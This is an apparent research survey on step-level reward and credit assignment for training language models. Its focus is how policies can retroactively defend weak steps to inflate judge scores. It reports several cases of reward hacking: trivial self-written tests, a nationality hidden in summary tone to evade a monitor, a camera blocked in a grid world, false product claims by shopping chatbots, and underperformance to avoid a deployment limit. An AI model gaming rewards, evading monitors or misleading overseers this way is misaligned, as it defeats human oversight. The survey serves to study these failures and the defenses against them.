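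Written reasoning has no tool calls, but a trainer can divide it into segments. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) credit a segment only if it makes the correct answer more probable than every earlier prefix did. Suppose the correct answer's average log-probability rises from −5 to −3, falls to −4 after a mistake, and returns to −3 after a correction. The three segments earn 2, 0 and 0. If a correct solution is longer than the median correct solution in its group, the trainer also deducts a penalty, mostly from the segments that contributed least.

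A closing defense of an earlier step would therefore get no reward and might be penalized. The correction gets no reward either, although its gain protects it from most of the penalty. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's reasoning became 56.3% shorter and its average accuracy on six problem sets rose from about 42% to 46.5%. Li and colleagues did not measure how much of the deleted text was commentary.

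### Keeping the evidence and hiding the commentary

A less drastic remedy is to show the judge what the environment later returned but not what the policy wrote about it. The judge in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* worked this way, and hindsight improved training there.

The policy's text is harder to separate from the environment's when the environment returns text the policy wrote. An agent can save a note and reopen it, or write a comment in a program and then print the file. In one failed attempt recorded by Tao and colleagues, the agent searched a page for the phrase "loft drop trust exercise". The match it found was an echo of its own earlier query, but it gave the phrase as its answer. A judge reading the same log could make the same mistake. To prevent this, a developer would have to track who wrote each passage, since a passage's place in the log isn't enough to identify its writer.

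Hiding too much from the judge is also risky. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) gave the same judges the same text with and without the material the text was supposed to respect. In one test, three judges decided whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they left alone, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, but using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing documents.

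A judge that lacks this material can make responses worse. In another experiment, models revised their responses using a judge's feedback, and a program measured the share of the user's requirements that each response met. That share fell from 84% to 70% when the judge had not seen the instructions, but rose to 87% when the models were told to revise without any feedback. The feedback was written advice and no model was trained on it, but a trainer that used such a judge to reward steps would be relying on judgments with the same kind of error.

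The judge may not need to see everything, however. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, but false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the sentences of the full source and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. A step judge could similarly be required to cite a specific later observation whenever it scores a step above its prefix score, so that praise alone would not justify the higher score.

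Developers might also replace the hidden commentary with a reference answer. On questions with a single correct answer, adding that answer to the source material raised the judge's balanced accuracy by 0.051. News summaries can be correct in many ways, and adding a good reference summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618 because the judge began to flag accurate sentences that the reference didn't cover. Similarly, a judge comparing steps with one reference solution might penalize a sound but different approach. None of these experiments hid a policy's commentary while keeping its evidence, so they are better evidence for adding a reference answer than for hiding the commentary.

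### What if the policy writes everything?

A mathematical argument has no environment to separate evidence from the policy's commentary. The policy could do some of the work in an environment, for example by running its calculations as code. The judge could then see the results without the surrounding text.

Another option is to have a second model delete commentary before the judge reads the solution. In the puzzle about the powers of 7, this would make the silent and defended endings look identical. If the judge's scores otherwise stayed the same, both would sum to 1.9. The repaired ending would keep its proof but lose its admission, so step 1 would score 0.3 instead of 0.1, and the sum would be 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.0. Even a trainer that rewards every token with the sum would then favor the repaired ending.

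Hiding admissions from the judge removes the incentive to conceal a guess, but it also removes the stronger training signal that admissions provide against weak steps. Empty defenses would no longer lower the scores of the steps that contain them, so training would do less to correct a policy that already writes them.

The filter would also need a rule for what counts as work. A filter that removes only opinions would let through a defense written as a calculation, such as GPT-4's false factorization of 9,677, and the judge would still have to check it. If training rewarded defenses that pass the filter, the policy could learn to write more of them as calculations.

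### Sampling new continuations

A trainer can also replace the rest of the attempt instead of hiding it. A language model can restart from any point in a text if it is given the text up to that point. In *VinePPO* (2024), the trainer uses this to sample several new continuations from a point in the attempt and averages their outcome rewards. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a version for whole steps, in which a step's credit is the average after the step minus the average before it.

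Suppose 2 of 8 continuations succeed when they start just before the policy guesses the cycle of four, and 6 of 8 succeed when they start just after. The guess gets a reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, whichever of the three endings the policy originally wrote.

The main drawback is the computation required. With 8 continuations from each of 20 points, scoring one solution requires generating 160 additional partial solutions. The estimates are still noisy. If the true chance of success is 50% both before and after a step, the difference between two averages of 8 has a standard deviation of 0.25, so many useless steps will appear to help or hurt. On problems the policy never solves, every average is 0 and no step gets any credit. According to Zhang's survey, the estimate is unbiased only for the sampling procedure the trainer used.

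The usual alternative to sampling new continuations is a value network, which learns to predict success from the prefix. In the *VinePPO* experiments, such networks ranked candidate steps barely better than chance, while sampling continuations gave better results on mathematics problems.

If a program checks the final answers, a defense in a new continuation has no effect. But many tasks have no such check, so a judge would have to score the continuations. A policy that usually defends its weak steps will usually defend them in the new continuations too. In the earlier example, frequent defenses raised the average score of weak steps from 0.3 to 0.54, and averaging over new continuations from the same policy would also give 0.54. The score would no longer depend on the original defense, so its tokens would gain nothing, but weak steps would still score too high.

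A different policy could write the continuations, preferably one that doesn't tend to rationalize earlier outputs. Setlur and colleagues used a separate model, called a *prover*, for a different reason. They show that measuring progress with the policy's own continuations has, on average, the same training effect as using the outcome reward alone. Sampling from the policy itself, as *VinePPO* does, can therefore reduce noise but doesn't change the training objective. A separate prover does change it, because the prover may distinguish between steps from which the policy would almost always fail.

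The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count the best attempt. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^K

Suppose a step raises q from 0.2 to 0.4. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.59 to 0.87, a gain of 0.28. With K = 32, the prover almost always succeeds from either point, and the gain is less than 0.001.

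Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress from the prefix, so they did not have to keep sampling continuations during policy training. Policies trained with its predictions and an outcome reward were over 7% more accurate than those trained with the outcome reward alone, and learned about six times as efficiently. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy. But the learned verifier is another scorer that a policy might exploit.

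A separate prover might not stay neutral either. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, models adopted and defended an answer when the prompt presented it as their own earlier reply. A prover that continues someone else's solution in the first person might do the same, so telling the prover that another model wrote the beginning would be safer.

### Judging a reflection by what happens next

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, use new continuations to score commentary itself. Their agents can abandon an unpromising line of action, return the environment to an earlier state and try again. Before returning, the agent writes a short reflection on what it learned, which it can read during the next try. The reflection's reward is:

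progress in the new try − progress in the abandoned one

The environment measures progress, for example by counting completed subgoals. If the abandoned try completed one subgoal and the new one completes three, the reflection earns the difference, 2. A convincing excuse for the first try earns nothing unless it helps the second. The agent can't gain by performing badly first, because this reward trains only the reflection, and the actions in the abandoned try receive their own score.

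The comparison can overstate the reflection's value because an agent abandons tries that are going badly, so the next one would often go better even if the reflection were blank. Comparing reflections with one another, as the trainer does, removes some of this bias, but sampling tries with and without the reflection would measure its value directly.

On Minesweeper, the trained policy succeeded in 58.8% of games without returning to earlier states, 63.5% when it could return to them, and 95.3% with up to three attempts guided by reflections. The best competing method reached 70.8% under the last condition. Ye and colleagues tested the method only in games and simulations, which are much easier to restore to an earlier state than a live website or a shared database.

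### Telling the judge what drove the decision

The remedies so far limit the policy's explanation or replace it. A judge could instead receive evidence about whether the explanation is true.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, created a conflict between getting the right answer and following an instruction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B math problems, each with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use the solutions. A reward model gave correct responses high scores if they didn't mention the solution and lower scores if they admitted using it. When this reward model picked the best of 16 responses, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share that admitted using the book fell from 2.2% to 1.2%.

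To find out what had caused an answer, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one and asked the model again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used the solutions, then passed it to the reward model. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the first answer was correct and the second was not. In a similar experiment, they asked the model to choose a pronoun for someone in a given profession without relying on stereotypes, then replaced the profession with a neutral word.

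They then trained the model on the reward model's preferences. An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden information and the explanation did not say so. These are the rates with the larger of two reward models, based on the majority of 16 samples:

| Training | Math book | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary reward model | 39.0% | 26.0% |
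| Told whenever the answer changed | 34.6% | 11.1% |
| Told under the stricter rule | 34.3% | 15.2% |

The added evidence lowered the rate in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary training. It undid most or all of the damage in the pronoun task, but less than half of it with the math book. One reason may be that a sampled answer can change by chance, so a single comparison sometimes wrongly flags a model that followed the instruction and misses one that didn't.

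For step scores, the main attraction is that the policy no longer gains by staying silent. One of the imagined judges ignored defenses but marked down the guess about the powers of 7 only when the policy admitted it, so silence earned 1.9 and the repair 1.8. If the judge learned about the guess in every case, step 1 would score 0.1 after each ending, and the totals would be 1.7 for silence, 1.6 for the defense and 1.8 for the repair.

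The same kind of test could check a later justification. If a policy's output attributes a search to a date in an earlier document, the trainer could remove the date and see whether the policy still runs that search. But Ferreira and colleagues knew in advance which piece of information to remove. In an ordinary attempt, the trainer would first have to extract the stated reason from the text, and some reasons can't be removed. For example, a remark that a guess was "the natural place to start" doesn't refer to anything in the prompt that the trainer could change.

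### When hindsight makes a policy more truthful

Hiding later outcomes from the judge can also increase the reward for misleading text. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the customer could not. A language model played the customer, decided whether to buy, and compared the service with that in another conversation. In ordinary training, it gave this feedback immediately after its decision. In the other version, it first learned what would have followed from its decision, such as whether the television it bought had the required resolution.

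The researchers measured how well the customer's choice turned out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. With satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, the results for one 7-billion-parameter chatbot were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
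|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After simulated consequences | 0.41 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. In a later study, 200 people used chatbots trained in these two ways. At first, they were about equally satisfied, rating the immediate-feedback chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. After learning what they had bought, they rated the immediate-feedback chatbot 2.65 and the other 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%, respectively.

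Showing the judge the consequences helped because the chatbot could not explain them away. Liang and colleagues point out that the model simulating the outcome does not need to see the conversation. A false claim about a television can change whether the customer buys it, but not its resolution. Even when the chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, the actual benefit stayed positive, at 0.12. A retroactive justification is different because the policy writes it after the step and it affects only the judge's opinion.

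The experiment therefore supports hindsight based on outcomes but doesn't test hindsight based on commentary. It also shows a limit of prefix scores. Immediate feedback is similar to a prefix score of the advice, and the chatbot exploited it by making the evaluated text itself persuasive. Persuasion could also influence hindsight ratings if the chatbot sent the customer one more message after the purchase, before the rating. It might then learn to explain why the missing resolution didn't matter. Liang and colleagues did not include such a message, and they rated whole conversations rather than steps.

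### Using the score gap as a warning

A developer who wants to keep hindsight can at least measure how much the later text changes a step's score, most simply by subtracting the step's prefix score from its hindsight score. A large gap isn't by itself a sign of manipulation, since hindsight rightly raised the score for opening the microwave in the mug task.

A third score, computed with the later evidence but without the commentary, would be more informative. Suppose a judge scores the same step three times:

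| What the judge sees | Score |
|---|---|
| The prefix | 0.30 |
| The prefix, later work and the environment's responses | 0.35 |
| Everything, including commentary | 0.70 |

Evidence accounts for 0.05 of the 0.40 gap, and commentary accounts for the other 0.35. The commentary part, averaged over many weak steps, estimates b, the amount by which a defense raises an earlier score. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* compared only the first two kinds of score. Developers could track both parts of the gap during training. If the commentary part grew for weak steps while their prefix scores stayed the same, developers would have reason to read those attempts closely.

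The split depends on the order in which the judge receives the material, since commentary may matter less once the judge has seen a proof. A language model's scores also vary between readings, so measuring small gaps requires repeated scoring.

Even a reliable gap doesn't show whether the commentary misled the judge or pointed out a real merit the judge had overlooked. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the steps independently, by running new continuations to see whether the steps helped or by examining the argument to see whether they were sound. A gap near zero doesn't prove safety either. Defenses that raise some scores can cancel out admissions that lower others, and if the policy has learned to put its defense in the same step as the weak claim, the prefix score already includes the defense's effect.

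## Can the incentive be removed by changing who gets the credit?

Hiding the policy's commentary from the judge can also hide useful admissions and explanations. A developer can instead let the judge read the whole trajectory and change which tokens are trained on its scores. A defense of an earlier output may still raise the judge's score for that output, but the tokens in the defense get little or no credit for the increase.

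### Training each step only on its own score

The most direct change is to train each step's tokens only on that step's own hindsight score. In the puzzle about the powers of 7, the third step then gains nothing if its defense of the guess raises the guess's score. Early steps can still get credit for distant results, because the judge sees those results before scoring the steps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* used almost exactly this rule and hindsight still improved training, so hindsight can help without passing one step's score to another step's tokens.

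The remaining problem is the indirect effect described earlier. When later outputs defend a weak step, the step keeps its inflated score, and training discourages it too little. The error is in the score, so changing which outputs receive it won't help.

The remedy also depends on where steps begin and end. If the policy chooses the boundaries, for example by starting a new paragraph, it can put a claim and its defense in the same step and collect the reward for both. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, training led some policies to put whole solutions into one step. Tool calls and conversation turns are safer units because the environment's response marks the end of each one.

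Most trainers also add an outcome reward that applies to every token. If a judge sets this reward by grading the finished response, a persuasive defense can raise the grade, and the tokens that make the defense still receive part of the gain.

### Replacing observed consequences with foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined step-only credit with a restriction on what the scorer may know. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a policy earns undeserved reward through several steps that would not earn it separately. The two objectives are:

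ordinary training: maximize the reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions

MONA: maximize the reward for this action + the overseer's approval of this action

The *overseer* is a person or model that estimates how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training is *myopic* because an action earns nothing from later rewards. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking actions whose future value the overseer can recognize in advance.

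Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to prove that MONA reduces the set of quantities a policy has an incentive to control. A policy has an incentive to control a quantity if its action can affect its reward through that quantity. Under ordinary training, this is true of every later state and reward. Under MONA, it is true only of the state the action immediately produces and the reward and approval for that action, so the policy can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

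They tested the method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the tests had a weight of 0.1, and the reward for the code was mainly the fraction of the model's own tests that the code passed.

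Suppose the judge gives both easy and thorough tests full marks, worth 0.1, and the code passes all the easy tests but only six of the ten thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for easy tests and 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so the policy gains nothing by making the tests easy.

Across ten training runs per method, ordinary training produced policies that wrote correct but trivial tests, often with the same expected output in every case. These policies earned more training reward than the MONA policies but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The prompt told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment measures the effect of the incentive, not how often such cheating occurs in normal use.

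In the second setting, the policy summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale up to 1, but the policies trained normally had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one case, the policy wrote that a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

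Changing the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary policies' performance but didn't affect that of the MONA policies. The MONA policies scored about as well as a policy can without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method five times.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 on each step when it didn't. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The intended solution used one box, but an agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Agents that optimized over enough future steps did this, but the fully myopic agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent had to optimize further ahead to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the exploit.

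In all these exploits, an early action influences a later reward, whereas in retroactive justification a later action influences an earlier score. MONA should prevent this too, because the overseer fixes each approval before the policy writes the next step, but none of the experiments tested it.

### Can the approval wait for later events?

Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on direct observations of an action's consequences, although it can depend on predicted consequences. An approval in MONA is therefore close to a prefix score with foresight, and adding a hindsight score would undo much of MONA's protection.

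Their diagram shows that if the judge scores step 1 only at the end, step 1 can affect its own score through everything the policy writes afterwards. So even with step-only credit, training would favor guesses that lead the policy to defend them successfully.

An experiment with the loan applications shows a similar effect. Instead of asking a judge to approve each summary, the researchers had a frozen model make the loan decision from it and used the result as the approval. Although training was still myopic and the frozen model could not learn to cooperate, the policy quickly learned to encode the nationality again, this time in a tone that influenced the frozen model. Sampling new continuations, as *VinePPO* does, could have the same weakness when the reward for a continuation is imperfect.

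Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they expose it to real outcomes. In the safest, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves after the action. The researchers expect that overseers will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does. A prediction market could supply better forecasts, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the exploit without understanding it. Simulating outcomes is riskier, and replaying the full trajectory and copying its rewards would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning.

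This advice conflicts with the *RLHS* experiments, in which showing the judge simulated consequences made a shopping chatbot more truthful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight can correct deceptive single responses, but they prefer to use foresight and improve the overseer to address those responses. The better choice depends on which exploit is harder to detect. A false claim about a television is a single step that an overseer with the product details could catch, whereas each step of a longer plan might look harmless.

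In an older forum exchange about how a company might train a powerful AI, participants discussed the opposite approach. One expected developers to give a model their best-guess reward immediately and revise it as more information came in, even when each task lasted only an hour. The participant thought this was the natural default because it would let training continue without delay and improve the model's long-range planning. Another replied that such training might cause the model to care about outcomes months away, which seemed close to what would make it a major danger.

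The participants' argument, which neither supported with an experiment, extends the concern about hindsight scores beyond the end of a trajectory. If a developer edits rewards for months, anything the model writes during that time, including reports on its own past work, could affect its earlier rewards. Step-only credit would keep the edited rewards from reinforcing those reports, but it would still reinforce earlier actions that lead to flattering reports.

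### What does MONA cost?

Training with MONA rules out any strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained on those experts' approval would probably not have learned to play it.

How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. The researchers proved that if the approval for an action equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In practice, they expect MONA to earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. They do not recommend it for current systems because they think it is better to look for exploits and fix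 them.

Single-step exploits also remain. In the programming task, the policy could still write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. MONA allows the policy to explain an action before the overseer scores it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this makes single-step exploits more likely. One such explanation is a defense of a weak guess, given in the same step as the guess.

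They advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and small enough that no single step can do unacceptable harm. A trainer can also compromise by letting each action earn rewards from a few later steps, which usually improves performance and increases the risk of exploits. In one small counterexample, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the longer view favors a path that turns out badly later. MONA removes the reward for learning multi-step exploits, but a policy might still find one by accident or have learned the tendency elsewhere.

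### Fixing the total with an outside check

Another remedy keeps the hindsight scores but uses them only to divide up a reward that the judge does not control:

credit for step t = R × score of step t / sum of all step scores

Here R comes from an outside check, such as a program that compares the answer with the correct one. A defense can move credit between steps but cannot increase the total. RUDDER also keeps the total fixed, but it divides the credit using predictions instead of a judge's scores. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER more literally to written reasoning. It divides a reward of 0 or 1 among segments according to how much each one changes the expected result, using a small set of reference answers to help estimate that change.

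If the trainer gives every token the whole of R, the step scores cancel out and training is the same as with the outcome reward alone. To benefit from hindsight, the trainer has to give each step its own share, but a later step can then gain by making earlier ones look worse.

*DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, divides each trajectory's credit among its steps. A judge rates the trajectory against a list of criteria and cites the steps that justify each rating. The trainer converts the citations into a quality score Q between 0 and 1 for each step. A step's weight is Q if the trajectory's advantage is positive and 1 − Q if it is negative, so good steps get more of the credit and bad steps get more of the blame. The shares always add up to the same total, and no step's credit has the opposite sign from the trajectory's advantage.

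In an invented example, a failed attempt has three steps with quality scores (Q) of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7. The steps divide a total of −1 in proportion to 1 − Q. The third step could shift the blame by defending step 1, which raises that step's score to 0.7, or by criticizing it, which lowers the score to 0.1.

| What step 3 does | Step 1's share | Step 2's share | Step 3's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about step 1 | −0.583 | −0.167 | −0.250 |
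| Defends step 1 | −0.375 | −0.250 | −0.375 |
| Criticizes step 1 | −0.643 | −0.143 | −0.214 |

Step 3's penalty is 50% larger with the defense than with silence, so training would discourage the defense. Criticism reduces the penalty even when it is unfair. Accurate criticism is useful, but a developer who adopts this rule should also check for policies that blame their earlier steps too readily.

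In *DRACO*, however, the judge determines the total as well as the shares. A defense that improves the judge's overall verdict can therefore create credit. In this example, the defense would be worthwhile if it reduced the total penalty by more than a third, because step 3's share would then fall below 0.250.

CriticSearch, by Zhang and colleagues, has a different weakness because its search credits total 0 when the critic labels every search Bad. Persuading the critic to approve one of those searches raises the total to 1. That search receives the whole point, so defending it in a later turn still earns nothing directly.

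### When the outside check fails

A fixed total reward is only as reliable as the check that sets it. A program that compares answers will accept a lucky guess. Dividing the reward among steps according to how sound they are could give the guess less credit, but only if a later defense of the guess doesn't lead the judge to rate it as sound.

Software tests can also accept dishonest work. *HACKTRACE* (2026), a study of cheating in code generation, sampled 319 solutions that had passed their tests during training, of which 89 were judged to be cheating. The sample covered 101 problems and took at most four solutions of each kind per problem, so it doesn't show how common cheating was.

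Penalizing suspected cheating may lead a model to stop submitting solutions. *HACKTRACE* compared penalties based on two different detectors over longer training runs. With one detector, the average share of attempts that contained no solution rose from 41% after 120 training steps to 90% after 360. With the other, it fell from 26% to 21%. Ordinary GRPO produced no empty solutions at step 120. One explanation is that the penalty for honest code wrongly flagged as cheating had become larger than the reward for passing, so submitting nothing was safer.

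Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with rewards from a process reward model and an answer checker. After 360 steps, the policy suddenly began to produce very long, repetitive responses that the checker failed to reject, and training collapsed by step 365. Withholding the reward from responses that a program flagged as repetitive did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

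### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Step scores can also go wrong because of how the trainer combines them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains that adding up the scores lets a few high-scoring steps compensate for incorrect ones. PURE, the rule by Cheng and colleagues, prevents this by judging a solution by its lowest-scoring step, which extra steps cannot raise.

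In their example, a problem about rotating a complex number, the policy wrote three steps that planned the solution and six that carried it out, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the planning more likely and the incorrect work less likely, so the policy was learning to plan without solving anything. The worst-step rule made all nine steps less likely, most of all the first incorrect one.

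In full training runs with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the summed version collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average accuracy on five sets of problems was around 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a policy trained only on checked answers.

The protection was temporary. By step 270, the policy's process rewards were rising while its real accuracy fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. Policies learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scored these steps using only the text so far, so its scores could not reflect the fact that no solution followed. Scores assigned with hindsight could, which makes this exploit an argument for them.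 Using checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems reduced the exploitation and raised the best average to 53.3%.

Later results suggest that how well the rule works depends heavily on the scorer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used PURE with two versions of the same process reward model, one trained with step labels and one without. With the labeled version, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy collapsed in under 50 training steps, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one collapsed after several hundred. With the unlabeled version, the smaller policy averaged four points higher than a policy trained on checked answers. A third policy eventually exploited both versions.

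PURE was designed to prevent padding, which is a different problem from defending a weak step. Its rule of scoring a solution by its worst step can even strengthen the incentive to defend that step, as in the earlier comparison of credit rules.

This gain is smaller when a solution has several weak steps. If the steps score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, a defense that raises the first to 0.7 adds 0.4 to the sum but only 0.1 to the minimum, because the second step is now the worst. The policy would have to defend both to gain more. This limit doesn't apply to a solution with a single unsupported guess, which is also where a judge is most likely to overlook the problem.

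### Rewarding an admission separately

Under most of these rules, admitting a guess can still lower the guess's score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward admissions without this penalty. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a *confession*, a report in which it lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments.

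A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The trainer applies this reward only to the confession's tokens, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for reporting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and evaluated it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if it broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

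Why wouldn't the model learn to deceive the confession judge too? Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually easier than maintaining a lie. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more. If the confession judge is just as easy to fool, a false denial also succeeds half the time. But a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did, so an honest confession may be accepted much more often. Honesty earns more whenever:

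chance that the judge accepts an honest admission > chance that it accepts a false denial

One experiment used the same weak judge to grade answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their real length, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

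Word counts are easy to verify once someone points out the error, but the unsupported guess about the powers of 7 might be harder to check. The judge could easily accept a confession, because the transcript contains no calculation before the guess. But the policy could also claim that it remembered the cycle from training, and the judge would have no way to disprove this. For steps like these, a false denial could succeed often enough to have a higher expected reward than a confession.

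### How far do confessions solve the problem?

In a follow-up analysis using a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, confessions after training were more likely to identify a specific failed objective and less likely to express uncertainty. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to check its work more thoroughly.

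Results became worse on one test, in which the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. A policy might similarly admit that a step was a guess without admitting that it later defended the step to improve the judge's opinion.

Most of the other failures occurred because the model was confused or had not noticed a mistake. Confessions may therefore work poorly for rationalizations that the model itself accepts. Because the confession format is fixed, a policy could also honestly report that it met every instruction without mentioning an unsupported guess, unless the developer asked about unsupported steps.

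Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions helped another model detect influences on an answer, such as a hint. In many cases, that model did worse with the confession than with the original reasoning, though confessions helped in some. They consider confessions and the original reasoning complementary, and note that confessions work even when the model writes no reasoning before its answer.

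Confession training would not remove the incentive to defend a weak step within the solution. The policy could defend the step, collect the higher hindsight score, and then earn a second reward for admitting that the defense was empty. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behavior, not to prevent it. Developers could use them to estimate how often defenses occur and to choose trajectories for closer inspection. Confession training encourages honesty by keeping the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the solution. Giving the confession to the judge that scores the steps would end that separation, because an honest admission could then lower the solution's reward.

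### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train each step only on its own hindsight score | Direct reward for defending an earlier step | Inflated scores for defended weak steps; defenses within the same step; early steps that set up a later defense | Steps need boundaries that the policy cannot move |
| MONA | Any effect of later text on an earlier score; rewards for setting up later exploits | Misleading the overseer within one step | No credit for value that the overseer cannot foresee |
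| Fixed total from an outside check, with a share for each step | Creating extra reward by persuading the step judge | Unfair criticism of earlier steps; inflated shares for weak steps; fooling the check | Needs a result that something other than the step judge can check |
| Fixed total from an outside check, paid in full to every token | Any gain from changing step scores | Full reward for lucky guesses; fooling the check | Loses the benefit of step scores |
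| Worst-step rule (PURE) | Padding a solution with high-scoring steps | Defending the worst step; exploiting errors in the reward model | Worked best with some checked answers |
| Separate reward for confessions | The penalty for admitting a fault, if the admission is in the confession | Defenses in the solution itself; faults the model doesn't recognize or the format doesn't cover | An extra report and a judge for it; step scores cannot safely use the confession |
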